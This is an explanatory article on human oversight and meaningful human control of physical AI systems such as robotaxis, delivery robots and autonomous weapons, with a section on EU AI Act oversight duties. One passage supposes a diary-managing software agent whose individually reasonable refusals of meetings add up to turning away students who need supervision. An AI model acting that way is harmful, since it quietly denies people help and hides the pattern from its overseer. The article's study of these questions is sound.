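# Human oversight and meaningful human control of AI systems in physical environments

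## What does it mean to keep a human in control of a machine that acts in the physical world?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts on it through a body, such as a car, robot, drone or weapon. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe it as the overlap between industrial robots, many of which have little ability to reason or choose, and chatbots, which can reason but have no body. They concede that the term is partly marketing to set recent products apart from older robotics. Usage also varies. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, counts simulated agents as embodied too, and reserves "physical AI" for systems that intervene in real processes, which could include a city's network of traffic signals. The relevant systems for human control are those that can physically injure someone.

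Three such machines illustrate most of the problem. A robotaxi carries passengers with no driver aboard. A factory robot, sometimes a humanoid (one with a roughly human shape), lifts and moves things near workers. An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons. People fly many armed drones remotely, and the dispute is about those that would choose their own targets. Such a drone would be an autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets based on sensor readings rather than human inputs. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) anticipates the use of such systems in policing as well as in war.

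### Why a body changes the problem

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, when a 9-year-old crossed its path from between stopped vehicles. The car braked but still struck her, and she reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary account by US crash investigators, a Waymo employee in Novi, Michigan, then called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. That employee was the human in the system, but these actions came after the collision and could not prevent it.

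A chatbot's wrong answer can hurt people, but usually somebody has to act on it first, and that person may have doubts. A moving machine can cause harm directly, and a chemical spill or a collision can't be undone. As the Shanghai team point out, researchers can restart a simulation from a saved state, but a physical system generally has no exact, easy reset.

A machine in the physical world can also affect people who never agreed to use it. The child in Santa Monica had not ordered a robotaxi or accepted its terms of service. Perlo and colleagues extend the point to privacy, since a mobile robot with cameras and microphones can observe people without their consent in places a fixed camera would not reach.

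Momentum also limits control, because a moving machine can't stop the instant it decides to. A car at 17 mph covers about 25 feet every second, and its brakes need time and distance to work. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the software detected the child as she began to emerge and cut the speed to under 6 mph, but the car was still moving at contact. Weapons show this limit more clearly. Heather Roff, a researcher on military autonomy, observes in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that nobody has physical control of a weapon after its release, whether it came from a sling or a missile silo.

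A machine that acts in the physical world can also be dangerous when it does nothing. A chatbot that fails to reply usually changes nothing, but a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle, a humanoid robot that loses power may fall on someone beside it, and a ship's anti-missile gun that doesn't fire lets the missile through. A person who can only stop such a machine or veto its actions therefore cannot always prevent harm.

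### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role by its place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting that the machine repeats. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied these terms to weapons, and many people still use its definitions. A weapon with a human in the loop delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets by itself, under an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop needs no human input.

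The British military's Reaper drone had people in the loop. The UK government told parliament in 2012 that every use of the drone's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew. A warehouse safety operator might be on the loop, watching a dashboard and camera feeds while robots navigate and pick items on their own. People were out of the loop during the Santa Monica robotaxi's emergency braking, because no one could have intervened while it happened.

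Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the spatial terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" hide the causal difference that matters. They call the person in the loop a gate, because the process yields no decision without that person's contribution. They call the person on the loop a switch, because that person can redirect a process that runs by default. A well-known scale of automation places the two at adjacent levels. At level five the computer acts only if a person approves, and at level six it acts unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. If the operator falls asleep, the level-five system does nothing, but the level-six system acts when the time runs out.

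The labels also apply to individual functions rather than whole machines. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, picks a route that its occupant may override, and brakes in an emergency with no chance of human correction. Of these three functions, only lane changing is "human-in-the-loop".

Even for a single function, a label such as "in the loop" or "on the loop" describes where a person sits, but not whether that person can change anything. Requiring human approval adds little control if the person approves every request. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever, and someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or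 awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The ability to override a machine can also provide little control, and Human Rights Watch counts some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision is so limited.

People can also influence an outcome without being in the loop when it happens. An engineer who sets the sensitivity of a car's emergency braking, months before it brakes for anyone, may have more influence on the outcome than any supervisor. Baum and Laux treat this as a form of corrective involvement in its own right, provided that people keep reviewing the setting in light of how the system behaves.

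### Control and oversight

"Keeping a human in control" can refer to two activities, control and oversight. Control means directing what the machine does, as when a pilot steers a drone or a manager caps a factory robot's speed. Oversight means watching a running system and intervening when something goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity, which an organisation has to assign to particular people, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe.

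Oversight and control can each exist without the other. The warehouse operator oversees robots whose individual movements nobody directs, while the drone pilot directs every movement, perhaps with no one checking the pilot. One person can also do both jobs, as a driver does who chooses the destination and then supervises the software. Baum and Laux regard this as a design problem because someone who helps run a process loses some of the distance needed to judge it. They suggest adding a second overseer, further removed from the process, who looks at patterns across many decisions.

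The distinction between oversight and control matters because people can mistake a promise of one for a promise of the other. A company may truthfully report that a person oversees its robots even if that person cannot direct them in the seconds when it matters. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

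People disagree about how much direct control to demand. Roff insists that "meaningful human control" consists of the processes and rules people create for design, use and accountability, and that it has never meant hands-on control of the weapon. She therefore finds talk of "the loop" unhelpful. Her correction is sensible, since hands-on control ends anyway when the weapon leaves the aircraft. But it also makes the standard easier to meet on paper, because an army can have excellent procedures and still send out a weapon whose next target nobody can predict.

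### Operating limits and the safe state

When nobody can steer a machine from moment to moment, people can still decide where and when it may act. Its operating limits specify the places and conditions in which it may act on its own, for how long, with how much speed and force, and on what targets. A robotaxi like Waymo's has such limits by definition. It uses "Level 4" automation, which the NTSB, citing the standards body SAE International, describes as driving without human intervention, but only in restricted areas or conditions. A factory robot's limits might be a marked floor area and a cap on speed whenever a worker is close, and a drone's might be a box on the map and a time window.

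Some weapons already depend on this kind of control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) notes that ship-mounted anti-missile systems attack automatically when their sensors detect certain indicators. The argument that their use is lawful is based on the operator understanding what will trigger the sensor and controlling where and for how long it runs.

The Santa Monica crash shows how much such limits can matter. Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison appears to assume that the human driver would have approached at the same speed. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough as it approached, given that it was drop-off time and there were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around (*Waymo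 AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

A rough calculation suggests why this is the better question. Under steady braking over a fixed distance, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces the square by 253 (289 minus 36), and the square root of 253 is about 16. So a car that began the same braking at the same spot at 15 mph would have stopped short of the child. This is only an approximation, since she was moving and braking is never perfectly even. Still, setting the car's speed two miles per hour lower in advance might have prevented the collision, which no supervisor in Michigan could have done. The street's 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

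Besides limits, a machine needs a safe state, because it may break down or enter conditions it cannot handle. The safe state is the condition a machine is put in when it cannot continue, such as parked, held still or powered down. Driving rules call this a minimal risk condition, and a Level 4 car has to reach it without human help. What counts as safe depends on the surroundings. After the collision, the robotaxi stopped in the traffic lane. This was right while a child was in front of it, but a few minutes later the car needed to be at the kerb. An aircraft cannot simply stop where it is, so a drone's safe state has to include somewhere to land.

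### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister assured parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36, a British group that works on weapons policy, replied the next month by pointing to a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. In it, the ministry described a drone that searches an area and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fired based on its own sensor data, and that this could be entirely legal.

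Article 36 saw that the minister's promise excluded very little, because somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so every weapon is under some human control. The group therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks and listed minimum requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The focus on individual attacks also mattered, since control would stop being meaningful if a weapon, once activated, went on to make several attacks that each needed fresh thought.

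The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly, partly because it was loosely defined. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining the phrase and records that campaigners and some states adopted it. Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, acknowledged that different actors were using it in different ways. According to Roff, Moyes, who ran Article 36, had privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate. Roff and Moyes wrote that the word "meaningful" served mainly to show that the idea needed further collective definition. Critics find that it still needs this, and the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* argues that the term has yet to supply a clear and enforceable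 standard for autonomous weapons.

The concept of meaningful human control also spread beyond warfare. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it a philosophical basis drawn from debates about free will, and researchers have since applied it to driverless cars, surgical robots and AI policy in general.

### What people want from control

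The most obvious aim of human control is safety. If fewer and milder injuries were all that mattered, human control would be only a means to that end, and people should let the machine take over wherever it is safer. Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver is an argument of this kind. Roff similarly argues that choosing an unguided mortar over a more accurate autonomous system, merely because a person fires the mortar, could kill more people.

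Others want humans to make decisions over life even where a machine has the better record. The advocacy group Article 36 argued in 2013 that these decisions require moral judgement. The laws of war forbid an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and no formula determines what counts as excessive, so a person has to judge. On this view, the law has force because the people making such judgements are free to break it and choose not to. A machine that reached the same verdict every time would not have chosen anything. The argument is strongest for weapons, whose purpose is to kill, and weaker for robotaxis, which are not deployed to decide who lives.

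People also want someone to be accountable when a machine causes harm. Human Rights Watch considered who could be held liable for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. It found that holding the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable would be hard and arguably unfair, and that punishing the robot would be pointless. Perlo and colleagues raise a similar civilian case, in which a highly autonomous robotic surgeon removes a healthy organ. The easy solution is to station a person beside the machine to take the blame, but that doesn't make the next patient any safer.

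These aims can call for different arrangements. A robotaxi may brake better than any human supervisor could, but if it injures a child, it may be unclear who is responsible. A soldier who carefully considers every strike and is accountable for each one may still kill more civilians than an autonomous weapon would have.

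## What makes human control "meaningful"?

People who agree that human control must be meaningful still disagree about what would make it so. Suppose a delivery robot is travelling along a city pavement at a brisk walking pace. A man steps backwards out of a shop doorway, the robot hits his leg, and he breaks his wrist in the fall. The robot's supervisor, who works in an office across town, has a camera feed and a stop button for it, but she also supervises forty other robots and is watching one of them when the collision happens. The company's operations manager chose the street and the speed. Its engineers knew from testing that the software is slow to recognise people moving backwards. Was the robot under meaningful human control?

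### Information, timing and accountability

Roff and Moyes wrote their 2016 briefing for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons, but they began with control over technology in general, so their account also applies to robots. Article 36 had earlier demanded information, human action and accountability. The briefing develops these demands and adds a fourth, that the technology be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user's information should still be current when a person starts the machine, there should be some way to intervene in time, and the people who are accountable should know beforehand that they will face consequences.

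The delivery company does badly on information, since the supervisor may never have heard of the engineers' finding. Timing is less clear, because for Roff and Moyes "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system may intervene instead of a person. A good automatic brake would count, so the supervisor's divided attention does not by itself show that control was missing. They place accountability mainly on the people whose actions most directly link the available information to the use of the machine. Here that is probably the manager who sent the robot down that street, though they want the wider organisation to be accountable too.

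All four elements come in degrees, and Roff and Moyes do not say how much of each is enough, which they expect to be a political choice. Their list gives the company good questions to ask, but the company and the injured man could both apply it and still disagree about whether the robot was under meaningful human control.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look for a firmer definition in the philosophy of free will, which studies what kind of control a person needs over an action to be responsible for it. They build on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Some philosophers hold instead that a responsible choice must be free of the ordinary chain of causes. If only humans can make such choices, then handing any decision to a machine destroys responsibility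 for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their model from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a responsible person has "guidance control" over what she does.

Guidance control has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, which means that a strong reason to act differently would usually change what the person does. For example, someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and agree that she ought to go out, but her phobia keeps her indoors. Second, the process must be the person's own. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. By contrast, a person who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin has made the coin part of her own way of deciding, so she is responsible for the result.

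Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine rather like the coin, as part of the process by which people act. They turn the two parts of guidance control into two conditions on the people and the machine together, called tracking and tracing, and consider both necessary for meaningful human control.

Tracking comes partly from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a true belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the facts, meaning that the person would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. A lucky guess fails this test. A program that learned to sort photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies also failed it. The program seemed to make no errors, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

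To be under meaningful control, a machine must track the morally relevant facts around it and the moral reasons of the relevant people, changing its behaviour in response to both. An accident-free record is therefore weak evidence that the delivery robot meets this condition, because the pavements may have been empty. The condition also covers what the robot would do if somebody stepped backwards into its path, and the engineers' tests had already shown that it might not stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only enough responsiveness for the purpose and the setting, so one weakness need not rule out meaningful control. But people routinely step out of doorways on a shopping street, so a robot used there needs to respond to them.

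The people whose reasons the system should respond to may be designers, lawmakers or the public, and need not include the supervisor. For driverless cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the traffic rules that society has set and some unwritten conventions between road users, but possibly not one driver's private interpretation of them. A pavement robot should presumably give way to people on foot, whatever its customer would prefer. The two philosophers acknowledge that deciding whose reasons count is itself a moral judgement.

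Tracing deals with who is responsible. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but he is still responsible, because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace responsibility back in the same way, through several people and machines. At least one person among those who design, deploy and use the machine must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to see that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

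The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them satisfies the condition, even though they intend no misuse. The delivery company may be in the same position. Its engineers know about the problem with people moving backwards, and its supervisor knows that she will get the blame. On this view, sending the engineers' test report to the manager who approves the streets might improve control more than giving the supervisor a bigger screen.

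Control of this kind does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is guilty for that reason. If the delivery company had deliberately set its robots to push through crowds, it would control them in the same sense.

### Control with nobody watching

Neither condition requires a person to watch the robot. If the robot responded reliably to the right reasons, and the operations manager understood both the robot and her own responsibility, the robot would be under meaningful human control even while the supervisor slept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. They write that control in the moral sense does not require anyone to be close to the event in space or time.

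Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stand between two camps in the debate on autonomous weapons. Peter Asaro, a critic of these weapons, holds that a person must take a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Roorda, who defends control through planning, replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before launching the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be exercised from a distance, but they doubt that present procedures achieve it. A general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can operate within the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its monitors are, and a rule requiring these judgments does not ensure that generals can make them. In 2018 they also judged that a robotic weapon that started attacks unsupervised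 in the disorder of a real battlefield would not be under meaningful control.

A machine may also respond to some reasons and miss others. Baum, Kiener and colleagues explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied this idea to cars by ranking reasons by their distance from the action. Near reasons are immediate and narrow, such as the intention to brake now, while distant reasons include plans, values and the rules of institutions. A self-driving car may slow, merge and give way correctly throughout a trip and still fail to serve its driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly.

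The ranking shows that the supervisor could have contributed little even with only one robot to watch. She can supply near reasons by telling the robot to stop, wait or go round. Distant reasons, such as the city's wish to keep its pavements comfortable for old people, have to guide the choice of routes, hours and speeds. She might also approve of every step in a harmful pattern without noticing the pattern. Baum and colleagues imagine a software agent that manages a research leader's diary. Each refusal of a meeting is reasonable, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision. Similarly, a fleet of robots might make a clinic's entrance hard to reach by passing it one after another, even if each robot passes politely.

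### Turning the conditions into a design

Engineers cannot build a system from an instruction to make it track human reasons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including van den Hoven, 2022) therefore proposes four properties to design for.

They begin with an explicit moral version of a machine's operating limits, which would specify where it *ought* to work as well as where it *can*. A hammer can injure people, but that is not an acceptable use of it. The delivery robot might be able to handle the pavement outside a hospital, but the company might still keep it away because many people there are frail.

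People and machines also need compatible models of the task and of each other. In a car, the danger is that the driver believes the software is in control while the software operates as if the driver is in control. The delivery company would have a similar problem if its supervisor assumed that a robot always calls for help when its software is uncertain, but the robot instead continued unless she told it to stop.

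The property most directly relevant to this case is that a person's responsibility for a machine should not exceed their authority over it, and that authority should not exceed their ability to use it. The supervisor has the authority to stop any of the forty-one robots, but she can notice trouble in only a few at once. The company cannot make her responsible for this collision just by writing it into her contract. It has to give her fewer robots, have them alert her earlier, or take the responsibility itself.

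Lastly, others should be able to link what the machine does to the decisions of people who know they are responsible. For the robot, this would mean having a record of who approved the street and who decided that the problem with people moving backwards was tolerable. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may require more than the original tracing condition. A manager who was merely in a position to understand the risk would leave no such record.

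The group arrived at the four properties through structured discussion and illustrated them with two scenarios, a partly automated car and a hiring program. They did not test whether machines with these properties hurt fewer people. They also accept that the moral limits will stay blurred, because values are hard to quantify and people disagree about them. They therefore want people, rather than software, to decide when a machine should depart from its limits. The supervisor of forty-one robots does not have time to make that decision.

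### Deciding beforehand

Wood (2026), who writes mainly about military uses, thinks the tracking condition is too strict. His counterexample is an office thermostat that its owner has set to 72°F. If a colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming to a meeting, the owner has a moral reason to raise the temperature, and the thermostat cannot respond to that reason. Yet the owner has only forgotten about the colleague, not lost control of the thermostat.

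Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that they count the people who operate a machine as part of the system that has to respond. An owner who remembers the colleague will turn the dial, so the owner and thermostat together track the reason. But this answer works only while the owner can reach the dial. Wood considers a version in which the owner can change the setting only early in the morning, and he still finds that the thermostat is under control all day. Much of the dispute about absent supervisors is about how long a setting chosen in the morning can continue to reflect the reasons of the person who chose it.

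For Wood, whether control is meaningful depends on how tightly the user has limited what the machine can do on its own. Some limits are physical. A weapon that carries a single grenade, for example, can't bring down a tall building. Users can add other limits, including which sensor readings count as a target. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibrations, so it can't reliably tell a tank from a bulldozer or a large tractor. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander has then determined in advance what the weapon is likely to hit, even though nobody is watching when it fires.

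Wood calls a machine "will-extending" when a person decides on an outcome, understands the machine well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and uses it to carry out the decision. With a "will-offloading" machine, the person leaves the decision to the machine. His main example is software that sifts intelligence and recommends targets. The recommendation arrives before the officer has formed a view, and it seems to rest on more information than anyone could read, so the officer is inclined to defer to it. An officer may therefore approve every strike without deciding on any of them. Wood does not think all such software has this effect, because design and training can make a difference. Where it does, the officer in the loop has less control than a commander outside the loop who chose the limits carefully.

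The delivery company could have both kinds of machine at once. If the operations manager knows about the software's weakness and restricts the robots to wide pavements and a slow pace, she is extending her will. If a man still gets hurt, she controlled the robot but not the outcome, as a soldier controls a grenade but not the path of each fragment. A supervisor who always clicks "continue" when a robot requests confirmation that the way is clear has offloaded her judgement, even though the robots wait for her permission.

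One drawback of Wood's account is that it sets a low bar for control. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it criminally. By that standard, a company that knowingly sent fast, heavy robots into a crowd would also have meaningful control of them. Wood accepts this because he regards control as a minimum condition, not proof that a use is acceptable. His argument also assumes that users are trying to obey the law, and it excludes machines that keep learning after release.

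### Deciding at the time

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini derive a human role from each of three aims. For safety, a person must stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. For accountability, there must be a person whom a court could fairly convict of a war crime. For moral judgement, a person must make the decisions about people's lives.

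Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that limits set in advance often fail to keep human control meaningful because the surroundings change. Israel's Harpy NG, a weapon that hunts for enemy radar, can circle an area for up to nine hours. In that time the enemy could move a mobile radar next to a school, and a judgement that was sound at launch would no longer hold. They add that machines make different kinds of mistakes from people. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. These tests show that a weapon with a better average record than soldiers could still make mistakes that any soldier would recognise, though they do not measure how often a weapon would fail in the field.

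Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single rule for human control of all weapons. By default, a person would choose each target, either unaided or from a program's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions, depending on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A gun that only shoots down incoming shells, in orderly surroundings, could fire by itself under a supervisor with a veto. If planners had already picked the target, a person would only need to confirm that nothing had changed. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would be a reason for more control.

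This view and Wood's lead to different conclusions about the British Brimstone missile. In one mode, it searches for targets inside an area marked by its operator. By Wood's criteria, an operator who understood the missile and had good reason to expect only enemy tanks there would be extending her will. Amoroso and Tamburrini call it a borderline case but think a link is missing, because the missile, not the operator, picks the vehicles. They accept advance limits as enough on their own only when the limits are so narrow that the person has plainly chosen the target, as with a salvo at one particular line of tanks. They also note that an early Brimstone, which had only the searching mode, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force urgently sought a version that let people select targets by laser. This is good evidence that a military user found advance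 limits insufficient in that campaign, though rules of engagement also reflect policy and may be stricter than control requires.

Human Rights Watch, like Article 36, has gone further and asked for human control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations" (quoted in Wood). Roff and Moyes give a legal argument for this. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. Roff and Moyes read this as a duty that people must carry out for each attack. If a weapon could go from target to target over a wide area on one order, an army might describe the whole operation as a single attack, and the duty would then require only brief thought at the start. They therefore demand a new human order before each attack.

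Wood calls such demands a ban in disguise. He argues that anti-missile systems could not work if a person had to decide on each interception, and that even a weapon that scatters several warheads might fail the test. He adds that "attack" in law can cover a large concerted effort as well as a single strike. The word "disguise" is unfair to Human Rights Watch, which said openly that only a ban could guarantee the control it wanted. Wood's point about missile defence is stronger, but Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions can deal with it while keeping the default. Roff and Moyes grant that one attack may involve many uses of force against many objects, and that nobody has settled how far apart these may be. Both sides therefore want a human decision, but they disagree about how much a single decision may cover.

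Delivery robots do not make attacks, so this demand would have to apply to another unit, such as each delivery or each passer-by. A human decision for each delivery would be easy to arrange but would not have protected the man in the doorway. A human decision for each passer-by might have protected him, but no one could make those decisions for forty-one robots. Since a delivery robot, like a robotaxi, should not decide who lives, a person's remaining jobs are to catch failures and answer for them. Following Amoroso and Tamburrini's method, a city might let one person supervise many slow robots on a quiet campus but far fewer, or none, on a busy shopping street.

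### Too many meanings

Robbins, a philosopher whom Wood cites, objects that people use the phrase "meaningful human control" as if it were clear, when each of its words has several senses. "Meaningful" may describe the human, who must then be a qualified supervisor. It may also describe the control, or refer to the things that matter in life, over which people would keep control. The human may be the designer, the operator, the government or the person affected by the system. Control may apply to the machine's training data, the conditions it encounters, its actions, or the decision to use it at all.

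Some of these senses are incompatible. "Human control" can mean control by a person, or it can mean control in a human style, which a machine might exercise alone. Robbins thinks the tracking condition allows the second reading, since a machine could respond to human moral reasons without any person taking part in its decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven guard against this with the tracing condition, which requires a person who understands the machine and her own role. Wood replies more generally that, although each word can be analysed separately, the debate centres on the relation between people and what their machines do.

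Wood's reply describes the debate fairly, but Robbins has noticed something the debate leaves out. All the accounts above give control to people who make, send, supervise or regulate the machine, and none to the man in the doorway. He might have caught a human courier's eye, but he can't tell whether a robot has detected him. A company could satisfy most of Robbins's senses together by training its supervisors, testing its software on people who move backwards, and fitting a light that shows when a robot has detected someone. The ambiguity does harm when a company does only one of these things and claims to have human control in general.

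### When reasons conflict

Tracking faces a deeper difficulty, because people's reasons may not settle what the machine should do. Suppose the robot had detected the man in time, but could avoid him only by swerving towards a cyclist or stopping abruptly in front of a woman with a pushchair. Thoughtful people could rank these options differently, so it is unclear what the robot would have to do to track the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people who accept their condition may still disagree about whether a particular machine meets it, because they disagree about the norms the machine should follow.

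Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds the account's use of "reason" ambiguous. As Baum and colleagues explain his argument, a reason may be a consideration that actually moves somebody, or one that really counts in favour of an action. A robot that hurried because its company cared only about punctuality would be tracking the first kind, which cannot be enough for meaningful control, so the account must mean the second kind. But the fact that a man might break his wrist is arguably a reason for everyone to avoid hitting him. A robot that tracks this reason is not thereby tracking the reasons of anyone in particular, although the account was supposed to help show who is responsible.

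Baum and colleagues reply that reasons belong to particular people because of their roles. Anyone has a reason to avoid injuring the man's wrist, but the operations manager has a special duty to protect people on the pavement because she sends robots there. A robot that responds to that reason is therefore responding to her reason.

They propose a procedure for handling conflicting reasons because they do not believe that anyone can write a complete rulebook. A consideration that favours an action in one case may count against it in another. The person in charge should write down the machine's purposes, its limits, the considerations that matter, and the conditions in which it must hand control back to a human. She should then inspect what the machine has done and revise the instructions. For example, she might find that the robots regularly stop in front of pushchairs to avoid cyclists,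 a choice she had not realised her instructions left open. People affected by that choice should be able to challenge it.

Where there is no single right answer, this procedure gives somebody the task of choosing an answer and defending it. Baum and colleagues hold that the person in charge owes an explanation for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did everything properly and deserves no blame. They admit that written limits and regular inspections can become empty formalities, and they leave aside cases in which several parties share the oversight, as a company and a city might on a public pavement. They also wrote about software agents, whose mistakes often do little harm before people learn from them. A research leader who discovers that her software has been turning students away can apologise and rearrange the meetings, whereas the operations manager learns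 from her robot's mistakes only after somebody has broken a wrist.

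## What do civil laws and safety rules require?

Civil laws rarely use the phrase "meaningful human control". They instead give narrower duties to the company that makes a machine, the company that runs it and sometimes the person sitting in it. The best known of these laws is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose Article 14 covers human oversight. But Article 14 has never directly governed cars, and because of an amendment in July 2026 it will not directly govern factory robots either.

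### Article 14, clause by clause

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If a surgical robot makes some cuts by itself while a surgeon watches, its manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online text current to 27 July 2026, requires manufacturers to build high-risk systems, including their displays and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters "in particular" where such risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. On a natural reading,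 a manufacturer that could fix a fault may not leave it in place and tell a surgeon to watch out for it.

Under paragraph 3, oversight must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The manufacturer can build the measures into the robot, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 describes what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". She must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies. The surgeon, for example, would need to know whether the software identifies tissue poorly when there is blood on the camera. She must also be able to interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what the machine misses, despite other available evidence.

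The same paragraph requires that the overseer be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". These powers suit some systems better than others. An overseer can reverse a wrong loan decision but not a surgical cut. Freezing a robot arm while its blade is inside the patient may not be safe, so the manufacturer has to work out what a safe state would be at each stage of the operation.

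Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a security robot identifying a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Governments can drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* separately sets out the hospital's duties as a deployer. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use and tell the manufacturer and the authorities. A supervisor responsible for forty-one delivery robots could reasonably argue that she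 lacks the necessary support, but Article 26 sets no maximum number of machines and no response time.

Neither article bans full automation. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, note that the Act allows it as long as people can oversee how the system functions. Where relevant, the system should also have built-in constraints that it cannot override. An automated system may therefore balance an electricity grid's load in milliseconds without a person approving each adjustment.

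### Which machines are high-risk?

A robot's software is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by listed EU laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The digital omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026 published on EUR-Lex, clarified that safety components include software whose failure would endanger health and safety, but not software used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by describing a robot's collision avoidance as a way to save time.

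The list of product laws has two parts, and Article 14 applies directly only to the first, Section A. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts, so it covers the surgical robot. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 1*, a copy of the list made before the omnibus, shows that Section B contains the laws on cars, farm vehicles, trains, ships' equipment and civil drones. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The AI Act's detailed requirements can apply to Section B products only through other legislation. The Act excludes purely military systems.

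Software can also be high-risk because of how it is used. For example, safety components used in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas or electricity are high-risk, whether or not they move.

The omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and for high-risk products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explained that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were not ready.

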